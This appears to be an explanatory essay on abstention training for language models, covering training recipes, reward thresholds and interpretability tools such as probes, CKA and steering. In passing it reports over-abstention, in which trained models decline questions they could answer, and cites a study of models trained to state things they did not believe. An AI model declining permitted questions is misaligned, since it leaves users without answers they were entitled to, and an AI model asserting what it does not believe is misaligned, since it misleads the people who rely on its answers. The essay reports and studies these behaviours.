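# Whether Abstention Training Changes a Language Model's Internal Beliefs or Only Its Output Policy

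## Abstention training and the tools for looking inside a model

Abstention training is fine-tuning (further training of an already capable language model on a chosen set of examples) that teaches the model to say "I don't know", or something similar, where it would otherwise guess. It is usually meant to reduce hallucination, in which a model gives fluent, specific and false answers. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers can measure from a model's outputs how well training reduces such guesses, but it is harder to determine what the training changes inside the model. The model's internal activity may already hold information about whether it knows an answer. Training might sharpen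 that information, or might leave it unchanged and alter only the output.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, asked two fine-tuned models what field Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in. The correct answer is physics. The model trained in the ordinary way, on questions paired with correct answers, returned "Music". The model trained partly on admissions of ignorance returned "I do not know the answer". Both models correctly placed the airline Lion Air's headquarters in Jakarta, so the abstaining model still answered some questions.

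Both models may carry the same internal trace of a failed recall, with only the abstaining model using it to produce its replies. Abstention training may instead have created or sharpened that trace. More simply, the model may have learned to decline questions about obscure people. The reply itself does little to distinguish these explanations. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, the abstaining model replied "It is impossible to know". That is false, since he died in Paris, and it matches word for word one of sixteen stock expressions of uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues used to build the training data.

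### Training recipes

A prompt can make some models abstain without abstention training. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes a prompt that tells the model to answer the question, or to reply only "I don't know" if it does not know the answer. This works only on models that follow instructions well, but it gives a useful baseline because it shows how much a model can be prompted to abstain before its weights are changed.

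R-Tuning, the basis for many later methods, starts from a set of questions with reference answers. Zhang and colleagues ran the untuned model over the set once and compared each prediction with the reference. They put the questions the model got right into a "certain" set and those it got wrong into an "uncertain" set. In the main version, they kept the correct answer in every training target and added a statement of confidence, "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. In a variant called R-Tuning-R, which produced the DuBridge reply, they replaced the answer to each uncertain question with an expression of ignorance. Later papers often use the name R-Tuning for this variant. Finally, they trained the model on these targets with standard supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each target token given the tokens before it.

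The sorting step can also work without reference answers. In another variant, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, computed the entropy of the answers (high when they disagree, zero when they all match), and treated the more uncertain half of the questions as unknown. Either way, the labels contain some noise because a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

After this training, models abstain mostly on questions they would otherwise have answered wrongly. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter R-Tuning-R model answered 44% of the test questions from familiar domains and got 87% of those right. The untuned model got 42% of all the questions right, but 79% of the ones the tuned model answered. These figures imply that the untuned model got only about 12% right among the questions the tuned model did not answer.

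The questions in the uncertain set are grouped together only because this particular model got them wrong, and nothing in their wording marks them out. To do well on new questions, the model must use something that correlates with its own failures. This could be an internal trace of whether recall succeeded, the topic, or the rarity of a name. The training objective does not depend on which of these the model uses.

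*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, reports that supervised recipes can also make models too conservative, so that they decline questions they could have answered, and that several groups turned to preference training as a remedy. Each training item is then a question with two responses, one marked as better. If the model can answer the question, the correct answer is marked as better than "I don't know", so the data explicitly labels over-abstention as a mistake. "I don't know" is marked as better than a wrong answer when the model can't answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

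In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of learning from fixed targets. A grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Its algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several responses to the same question. It calculates each response's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

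If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the rewards are 0 and −1, so the abstention has the higher advantage and becomes more likely. If the other response is correct instead, the rewards are 0 and +1, and abstention becomes less likely. In larger groups, abstention becomes more likely when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, and less likely when the reverse is true. A two-way reward (+1 for a correct answer, −1 for anything else) would give an abstention and a wrong answer the same score, so in a group of just those two, both advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing. When Wei and colleagues trained with the two-way reward, abstention fell almost to zero.

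Wei and colleagues also tried training the model more directly on the limits of its knowledge. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct, and gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on those questions. This did slightly worse than the plain three-way reward. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones was 32.7 points, compared with 37.2 for the plain reward. They suspect that labels fixed before training become outdated as the model changes.

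The recipe that needs the least data uses one problem and no answer key. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used it to train reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The problem asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call and gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the rate before it. The untrained models typically point out in their chain of thought that a rate is missing, then invent one and compute a price anyway. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model, given an added two-sentence prompt that permits abstention. The student writes a response without that prompt, and at every token, training reduces the difference (measured by reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the student's probabilities for the next token and the teacher's.

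Ten updates of 32 responses each raised the 4-billion-parameter model's success on unanswerable test questions from 47.0% to 86.1%. The teacher's prompt alone reached 74.8%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. The gains extended to history and graduate-level science. One payphone problem probably could not teach a model from scratch to recognise missing information in those subjects, so the result suggests that the model already had much of what it needed.

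### The answering rule behind the reward

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, and let p be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. Answering then has the expected reward

p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c.

If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c, and abstaining scores 0, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering when its probability of being correct, p, exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 1, as in TruthRL, the model should answer when p exceeds 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 with c = 3 and 0.9 with c = 9. With c = 0, the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

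Kalai and colleagues do the same calculation in reverse. An examiner who wants answers only above confidence t should deduct t/(1 − t) points per mistake, and they propose that benchmarks state both the threshold and the penalty in the instructions. (Their text lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) They argue that hallucination persists partly because of grading with c = 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

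If abstaining earns a reward of a instead of zero, the threshold becomes (a + c)/(1 + c). Wei and colleagues trained the same Llama 3.1 model from Meta with c = 1 and three values of a, and measured its behaviour on CRAG with retrieved documents supplied. The thresholds and shares of correct answers below follow from their figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
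| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

From the second row to the third, abstention rises by 9.7 points and correct answers fall by 6.1. So about 63% of the additional abstentions replaced correct answers, within the 50 to 75% that the rule predicts. The same calculation for the first and second rows gives 13%, well below the predicted 25 to 50%. These are net differences between separate training runs, so they are weak evidence. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if the reward moves a cut-off along some usable internal score. The table doesn't show whether training also improved that score.

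A trained model also may not follow the rule. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a threshold written into each prompt and a matching reward. Raising the requested threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the share of trivia questions it answered by only 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points in a control group whose reward ignored the requested threshold. One obstacle they identify is that when every sampled response to a question is an answer, a higher threshold subtracts the same constant from every reward, and the algorithm cancels that constant when it subtracts the mean. The threshold can therefore affect learning directly only when the samples include both answers and abstentions.

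The derivation treats p as given. The reward depends only on the output and the reference answer, so two models with the same outputs earn the same reward, whether they estimated p well, estimated it badly, or instead applied a rule of thumb about unfamiliar names. As Terven and colleagues put it, the rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true chance of success.

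### Unknown facts, unanswerable questions and forbidden requests

DuBridge's field is a fact that one model happened not to recall. The payphone problem has no determinate answer for anyone. Abstention is right in both cases, but for different reasons. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, warn against treating all unanswerable questions as one category, and separate impossible operations, missing evidence and false premises. With unknown facts and missing premises added, the main kinds are these:

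| Kind of question | Example | Why abstention is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unknown fact | What field did Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? | An answer exists, but this model cannot recall it |
| Missing premise | The payphone call without its opening rate | The question omits something the answer depends on |
| Missing evidence | A question about a passage that does not contain the answer | The supplied text does not settle the matter |
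| False premise | Why can mice catch cats? | The question presupposes something untrue |
| Impossible operation | What is the cotangent of −540°? | The rules of mathematics allow no answer |

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers an even wider range of questions, with 20 datasets that include subjective and outdated ones. It found that fine-tuning models for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are mostly trained. Training can evidently change abstention substantially without targeting it.

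The division matters for measurement because a fact unknown to one model may be easy for a larger one to recall, whereas a missing premise depends only on the question. An internal signal that tracks missing premises may therefore carry no information about failed recall, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

Abstention does sometimes extend to kinds of questions not seen in training. Zhang and colleagues trained models only on questions with reference answers, yet the models declined 87 to 99% of unanswerable questions, including ones built on false premises or invented creatures. But the test sets contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. The high rates are therefore weak evidence that the models could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

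Safety refusal is a different behaviour again, in which the model declines a request because it is harmful or forbidden. The wording can be identical to an abstention ("I can't help with that"), and Wen and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include refusal. A narrower definition that excludes refusal suits questions about knowledge better, because a model may know how to do what it refuses to explain. Training can also change one behaviour with little effect on the other. After Li and Gu's ten updates, the 4-billion-parameter model refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and it refused no harmless ones before or after.

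### Instruments for reading and altering activations

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. Activations are all the numbers a model computes while processing text, including the residual stream. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Researchers often examine the activations at the final token of a question, when the model has processed the whole question but has not started generating an answer.

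A linear probe tests whether activations contain a given piece of information. The researcher records activations for many questions, labels each question (for example, as known or unknown), and fits weights w and an offset b so that σ(w·x + b) predicts the label, where x is the activation vector and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) fit a probe of this form to separate questions a model answers correctly from questions it gets wrong. They use each question's distance from the dividing boundary, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, to measure how clear-cut it is, and keep only the clearest quarter for abstention training.

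The probe's weights w define a direction in activation space, usually called a truth direction when the labels mark statements as true or false. A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model's later layers use it.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that hedging in models' answers separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. Terven and colleagues reached 0.852 on trivia questions with a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to judge answers.

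The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is unaffected by the threshold between answering and abstaining. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. A model that reports 40% confidence on every question, and is right on 40% of them, has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Terven and colleagues made the original model's probabilities more accurate without improving its ranking. They rescaled its confidence scores on held-out questions, which cut the mean squared error of its probabilities from 0.314 to 0.189 and left the AUROC at 0.779.

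The logit lens, which needs no labels, applies the model's own output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and treats the result as a prediction of the next word. If "physics" ranked high at a middle layer but the model then output "I do not know", that would suggest the fact was available and something later overrode it. The readings are less reliable in early layers, where the stream may not yet be in a form the output matrix can decode.

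A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features and interpret each one by looking at the texts on which it is active. The method can find signals that nobody thought to label, but the reconstruction is imperfect and the interpretations depend partly on judgement.

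The tools described so far only read a model's internal state, whereas steering changes it. While the model generates, the researcher adds a chosen direction d, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream and checks whether the output changes. Du and Hu use the difference between the average activations on impossible and answerable questions, after removing the main ways in which answerable questions differ from one another. They add this direction at four strengths, with both signs, and compare the effect with that of random directions, because a large enough addition in any direction will disturb a model.

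Researchers can also compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine between Du and Hu's direction for impossible questions and the direction for safety refusal was 0.087 across 11 models, each tested on mathematics and on code. This near-zero value is another reason to distinguish abstention from safety refusal.

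Low-rank fine-tuning, usually LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes each original weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 adjustable values instead of 16.8 million. Wen and colleagues cite work in which low-rank fine-tuning led to less over-abstention and less loss of general abilities than retraining every weight. The low rank limits the form of the correction to each matrix, but it does not guarantee that the activations stay close to their original values.

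To compare activations before and after training, researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same inputs through both models, subtract the averages, and collect the activations in two matrices X and Y with one row per input. Linear CKA is then ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 when the two sets of activations match up to a rotation and an overall change of scale. The directions with the most variation dominate CKA, so it could stay almost the same even if training removed a low-variation direction that encoded the model's uncertainty. CKA also stays at 1 under a pure rotation, even though the rotation moves every direction. A frozen probe, fitted before training and applied unchanged afterwards, can detect such a rotation because the probe's direction no longer lines up with the information.

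## What would count as a change of belief

Suppose a model answers "Music" to the question about Lee DuBridge before abstention training and "I do not know" afterwards. One can picture its reply as the result of a chain of steps, any of which training can change. As the model reads the question, a knowledge signal forms in its activations, stronger when recall succeeds than when it fails. Later layers combine that signal with other influences, such as the wording of the prompt, into a tendency to abstain. The model abstains if this tendency passes some threshold.

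In a threshold change, the model abstains at a lower level of doubt, and nothing earlier in the chain changes. The signal for DuBridge was already weak before training, but now it leads to abstention. In a readout change, training ties the decision to abstain more closely to the knowledge signal. For example, the model might have abstained mainly when a question sounded tentative, but after training it abstains when recall fails. A representation change affects the signal itself, which can become sharper, move to another direction in activation space or disappear. A knowledge change affects which facts the model can recall, so the model might decline some questions because training made it forget the answers.

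These changes can occur together, but each should produce a different set of measurements when it occurs alone. The predictions below assume a probe that separates known from unknown questions at a point before the decision to abstain. The accuracy column refers to tests in which the prompt or sampling method rules out abstention. Steering means pushing the activations towards the "known" side.

| Change | Frozen probe (AUROC) | Refitted probe (AUROC) | CKA | Accuracy when the model must answer | Steering |
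| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Same | Same | Near 1 | Same | A constant push reverses the effect of training |
| Readout | Same | Same | Near 1 up to the readout, perhaps lower after it | Same | The same push changes abstention more than before |
| Representation: sharper signal | Higher | Higher | Can stay near 1 | Same | The same push reverses fewer decisions |
| Representation: moved signal | Lower | Same | 1 for a pure rotation, otherwise lower | Same | The old direction loses its effect, but a refitted one works |
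| Representation: erased signal | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Can stay near 1 | Same | No direction works |
| Knowledge | Lower with old labels, same with new ones | Lower with old labels, same with new ones | Little guide | Changes | Pushing the model to answer gives wrong answers on forgotten facts |

### A worked example

Suppose the knowledge signal is normally distributed with mean +1 on questions the model can answer, mean −1 on questions it can't, and standard deviation 1 in both groups. An ideal probe then has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that a random known question has a higher signal than a random unknown one. The model abstains whenever the signal falls below a threshold.

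With the threshold at −2, the model abstains on 16% of unknown questions and 0.1% of known ones. Moving the threshold to 0 raises these figures to 84% and 16%. The AUROC stays at 0.92 because no question has changed its place in the ranking, even though the increase in abstention would look like a great success for abstention training.

With a poor readout, the decision to abstain depends on the signal plus unrelated noise, here with a standard deviation of 2. The total standard deviation is then √5, and the AUROC of the model's tendency to abstain falls to Φ(2/√10) = 0.74, while a probe on the signal itself still scores 0.92. If training removes the noise, the behavioural AUROC rises to 0.92 and the probe's score does not change. If training instead moves the means apart to +1.5 and −1.5, the probe's score rises to 0.98.

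| Case | Probe AUROC | Behavioural AUROC | Abstains on unknown | Abstains on known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Means ±1, threshold −2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 16% | 0.1% |
| Means ±1, threshold 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| Means ±1, threshold 0, noisy readout | 0.92 | 0.74 | 67% | 33% |
| Means ±1.5, threshold 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 93% | 7% |
| Means ±2.24, threshold 0, noisy readout | 0.999 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |

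The last row starts from the noisy model and keeps the noise, but moves the means further apart until the model behaves as well as the one in the second row. Both models abstain on 84% of unknown questions and 16% of known ones. The improvement comes from less noise in the readout in the second row and from a stronger internal signal in the last, so better behaviour alone can't show that the representation changed.

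Steering distinguishes some of these cases. Steering by 1 towards the "known" side cuts abstention on unknown questions from 84% to 50% with the clean readout, but only from 67% to 50% with the noisy one. With the means at ±1.5, the same steering cuts abstention from 93% to 69%.

The example also shows how a change in knowledge can distort a probe's results. Suppose training taught the model the answers to a fifth of the unknown questions, but a researcher kept the old labels. Those questions would now have signals like the known ones, so the probe's AUROC would fall to 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.84, even though the signal would separate known from unknown questions as well as before. The researcher can avoid this error by having the model answer every question again after training and relabeling the questions.

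Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, is a standard way to separate the threshold from sensitivity using behaviour alone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give a formula for each. Let H be the rate of abstention on questions where abstaining is right, F the rate where it is wrong, and z the inverse of Φ. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the criterion, which reflects the threshold, is c = −½(z(H) + z(F)). In the worked example, moving the threshold from −2 to 0 leaves d′ at 2 and lowers c from 2 to 0. The noisy readout has a d′ of 0.89.

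Dong and colleagues applied this idea to a related decision, whether a tool is worth using in a described situation. They steered four models towards saying yes, then trained an unsteered copy of each to imitate its steered version. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the criterion moved from +2.33 to −2.11, while accuracy rose only from 60% to 64%. Sensitivity did not change significantly in any of the four models, although a stricter test could confirm that it stayed the same in only two. Training the Qwen3 model on correct labels also moved the criterion, but it raised sensitivity from 0.47 to 1.09 and accuracy to 78%. It appears that training can shift the criterion with little change in sensitivity, but that ordinary supervised training can change both.

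*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies a similar analysis to successive releases of models that act as agents. Between two DeepSeek releases, d′ barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while the criterion shifted towards acting, which is the pattern a threshold change would produce. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78, so a threshold change can't fully explain the difference between those two models. A sharper signal, a cleaner readout and better knowledge would each raise d′, and behavioural data of this kind can't distinguish between them.

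Separating a change of belief from a change of readout requires looking inside the model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this for six base models and their post-trained assistant versions. One task was to judge whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes could decode the truth at or near the maximum score in every model, yet several base models answered poorly. Post-training fixed the answers, as we would expect if it changed the readout.

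Post-training made models worse at another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. Probes separated the texts well, but the models' answers often scored human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Moving a threshold can't reverse the ranking, because it shifts the cut-off for all texts alike, so the readout must have used the information the wrong way round.

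Even for negated statements, the repair involved both the representation of the statement and the processing that followed it. Laubrock located the repair by copying internal states between the base and post-trained versions of four models. From the middle layers onwards, it was in the tokens after the statement, where the model works towards its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one model.

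### Where the measurements can mislead

Whether a probe can distinguish a change in representation from a change in readout depends on which layer it is applied to. The decision to abstain must appear in the activations shortly before the reply, so a probe there may improve after training even if the original signal of uncertainty, several layers earlier, is unchanged.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o before abstention was possible, and again after an instruction had set the level of confidence required for answering. With the later measure, abstention depended almost entirely on confidence, and the instructed threshold added little. The threshold had apparently already affected the later measure, which therefore reflected the abstention policy as well as the model's doubt. A study comparing a model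 before and after abstention training should therefore also probe at the end of the question or earlier, when the model has had less chance to decide whether to answer.

A threshold change and a readout change both predict a stable frozen-probe score, so that score can't distinguish between them. For example, the frozen probes that Li and Gu fitted before their ten updates averaged 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 on the trained one. These results rule out an erased signal and a large change in its direction, but they don't show whether the model now abstains at a lower level of doubt or uses the signal more.

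Frozen probes also tend to keep working after other kinds of fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that tools built on a base model often work on its chat version, with exceptions. If a frozen probe still works after abstention training, that may therefore be typical of fine-tuning rather than specific to abstention.

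CKA is an even weaker guide because it can overlook a low-variation signal. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes between different models and found that better-aligned representations did not mean that the probes transferred better.

### When a signal deserves the name belief

A researcher may be able to decode a signal that doesn't affect what the model does. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster makes accurate predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes those predictions nor trades on them. Likewise, a probe's outputs may be accurate without being the model's beliefs.

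The same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, later proposed four standards for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they say that a representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the decoded verdicts are mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Accuracy alone is not enough, because researchers can only fit a probe on statements whose truth is settled. In those statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online, so the probe may be detecting one of those instead of truth.

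Coherence requires that a model that counts a statement as true also count its negation as false, and that rephrasing the statement not change the verdict. Testing for this needs no answer key. But a probe for "true and widely believed" would pass the basic consistency check as well as a probe for truth, because the probability that a statement is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, equals 1. The same holds for any other property in place of "widely believed". When Levinstein and Herrmann fitted probes for consistency alone, the probes mostly learned to detect the word "not", and their accuracy was 50 to 57%.

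Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, from city locations to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this requirement on practical grounds. A model could track truth differently for every subject, but then nobody could decode its beliefs about a new subject.

To use the representation, the model must rely on it when producing its reply. The natural test is to alter the representation and see whether the model's performance degrades in the expected way. Correlation with behaviour is weaker evidence. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that truth probes predict whether a model will retract its own wrong answer, and suggested that the probes may detect awareness of error more than factual truth. That would make the probes relevant to abstention, but their predictive success alone doesn't show that the model uses what they detect.

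Abstention training involves two beliefs, one about what DuBridge's field was and one about whether the model knows the answer. The knowledge signal may be the second belief. It would meet the four standards if it predicted correct answers, stayed stable when questions were rephrased, worked across topics and influenced abstention.

By these standards, a threshold change alters neither belief, because the signal is as accurate as before and the model uses it in the same way. A readout change is harder to classify. The signal carries the same information, but the model relies on it more, so it meets the standard of use more fully. Training could therefore turn a signal that was only decodable into something closer to a belief, without changing what a probe can read from it.

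Some accounts of belief do not require an inner representation. Decision theorists infer a person's beliefs from preferences, and some philosophers infer them from speech and conduct. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model mainly because behavioural evidence about language models is limited. On a dispositional view, a belief consists partly in what one is ready to say and do, so a change in output policy is itself some change of belief, even if every activation before the final decision stays the same.

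The more of a model's dispositions change together, the more its belief has changed. Suppose a model used to say that DuBridge was a physicist and now declines to answer. Most of the belief is intact if the model still picks physics from a list of options and still relies on DuBridge having been a physicist when asked which colleagues he might have had. Little of the belief is left if those responses have changed too.

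Some researchers measure belief in roughly this way. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) checks whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions, and finds that larger models are consistent more often. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and find that, for highly capable models, it predicts responses to new prompts well.

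The dispositional view also implies that training a model to abstain often removes no belief. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, it had no stable disposition to assert any one of them. Training it to decline would stop it from guessing and perhaps add a belief about its own ignorance.

Neither approach settles what it takes for a belief to persist through training. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model's beliefs could change as its weights change, but deliberately set no standard for how the earlier and later beliefs should relate. Verifying a model's beliefs is also difficult in practice. *Did you lie?* (2026) examined models that researchers had trained to say what they supposedly did not believe, and found that many did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said.

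### Why true and false are not enough

Most truth probes sort statements into true and false. This is a poor fit for abstention because the important cases are statements the model has no belief about. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) defines three classes. A statement is true for the model if the model's knowledge supports it beyond some threshold, false if that knowledge supports its negation beyond a threshold, and neither if the support falls short in both cases.

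The true or false labels in a dataset can hide a third class, statements that the model has no grounds to judge. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, and a researcher will label it that way. If the model's training data never mentioned Bissau, the model has no grounds to call the statement true or false, but a two-class probe must still classify it as one or the other. A probe score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain, or that the probe can't read the model at that point.

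Uncertain statements, the third class, seem to need a direction of their own rather than a point halfway between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 models with true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Two-class probes could give no label when the score was not decisive, but they still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. Three-class probes did much better. Their directions for true and false were not opposites, so one axis could not replace them.

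A two-class probe can misrepresent how abstention training changes a model's beliefs, because it classifies every statement as true or false. If training moved unknown statements from the probe's "true" side to its "false" side, the model would appear to have come to disbelieve them, even though it may have had no belief about them before or after training.

The evidence for a distinct "neither" signal relies on invented names, which is an important weakness. These names are unusual strings of letters, so a probe could learn to detect unfamiliar words instead of missing knowledge. A direction fitted on names like Staakess and Marbate may not work on questions about DuBridge, a real person with an ordinary name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves call for tests on more natural examples.

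### Controls for a probe

A flexible probe with many activations to choose from can sometimes separate any two sets of examples, so one control is to test it on a model with random weights. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, randomized the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and fitted four kinds of probe to its activations on statements about animals. On held-out statements, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real weights, so the model must have learned the information in training. That information could still be about wording, so it is useful to also train a classifier on the text alone. If that classifier can separate known from unknown questions by how rare the names are, a probe's success at the same task is little evidence about recall.

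Researchers can use negated statements to test whether a truth probe detects truth or only something correlated with it. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an existing probe on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe classified 81 to 83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37 to 41% of their negations. Adding other negated statements to the probe's training data raised its accuracy on these negations to between 53 and 60%.

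Bao and colleagues fitted probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations. The probes failed in all six topics for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and passed in all six for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model, although the threshold was generous, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass. They argue that the failures were due to the model rather than the probe.

The choice of layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) found that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, probes in layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on simple statements about cities but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated versions, meaning they almost always scored false negations above true ones. Probes in the middle layers did well on both. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last few layers, so an early layer can't explain their result, and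 the weaker model is the likelier cause.

A probe should also transfer to tasks other than the one it was fitted on. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) checks this by fitting truth probes on three subject areas and testing them on a fourth, rotating through all four. It then applies the frozen probes to fine-tuned models. A probe that works on simple facts may still fail on harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions became unreliable when the model had to count or compute intermediate results. An instruction to judge correctness also changed the directions, so comparisons of a model before and after training should use the same prompt.

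The last control is to refit the probe after training. A frozen probe with a fixed cut-off can fail because all activations have shifted past the cut-off. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a fresh probe would still separate the two classes in this case. Laubrock standardises each model's activations separately to correct for such shifts. He fits probes on each version of a model, tests them on the other version, and compares their scores with those of probes fitted and tested on the same version. The loss in d′ measures how far the direction itself has moved.

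Refitting a probe can also introduce differences. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an analysis of about 2,000 probes in which the choice of contrasting system prompts used for fitting accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC. The old and new probes therefore need the same questions, prompts and fitting procedure, but their labels should reflect what each version of the model can answer.

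## Internal signs of doubt and truth in ordinary released models

A released chat model can have a clear internal signal that a question has no answer and still answer it. Meta's chat model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct does this on SelfAware, a set of 2,338 answerable trivia questions and 1,031 unanswerable questions, such as "Did we invent math or discover it?" A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, at layer 15 of 32, separates the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4% (the average of its accuracy on each kind). Yet the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

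A high threshold for abstaining doesn't explain these results, because the model also abstains on 27% of the answerable questions. Its d′ is about −0.1, so its abstentions don't track answerability, and moving the threshold would not help. Training would have to change the model's readout to make it decline the right questions. However, SelfAware counts a question as answerable if anyone knows the answer, so the model may have been right to decline some trivia that it could not recall.

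The signal's strength is also unexpectedly related to abstention. The table shows each question group's average position along the line through the mean activations for unanswerable questions (negative) and answerable questions (positive).

| Kind of question | Model abstained | Model answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answerable | +1.56 | +1.43 |
| Unanswerable | −1.47 | −1.82 |

Among the unanswerable questions, those the model answered lie further towards the unanswerable end than those it declined. If the signal drove abstention, the order would be reversed. The gap of 0.35 is only about a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily, but with this many questions it is unlikely to be chance.

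These results cover a single model, and a small model (Qwen 2.5 3B) judged which replies counted as abstentions. A person checked 15 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them, but a judge that was wrong 18% of the time would get 15 out of 15 right about once in 20 tries. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody altered the signal to see whether abstention changed.

### How much of the signal is wording

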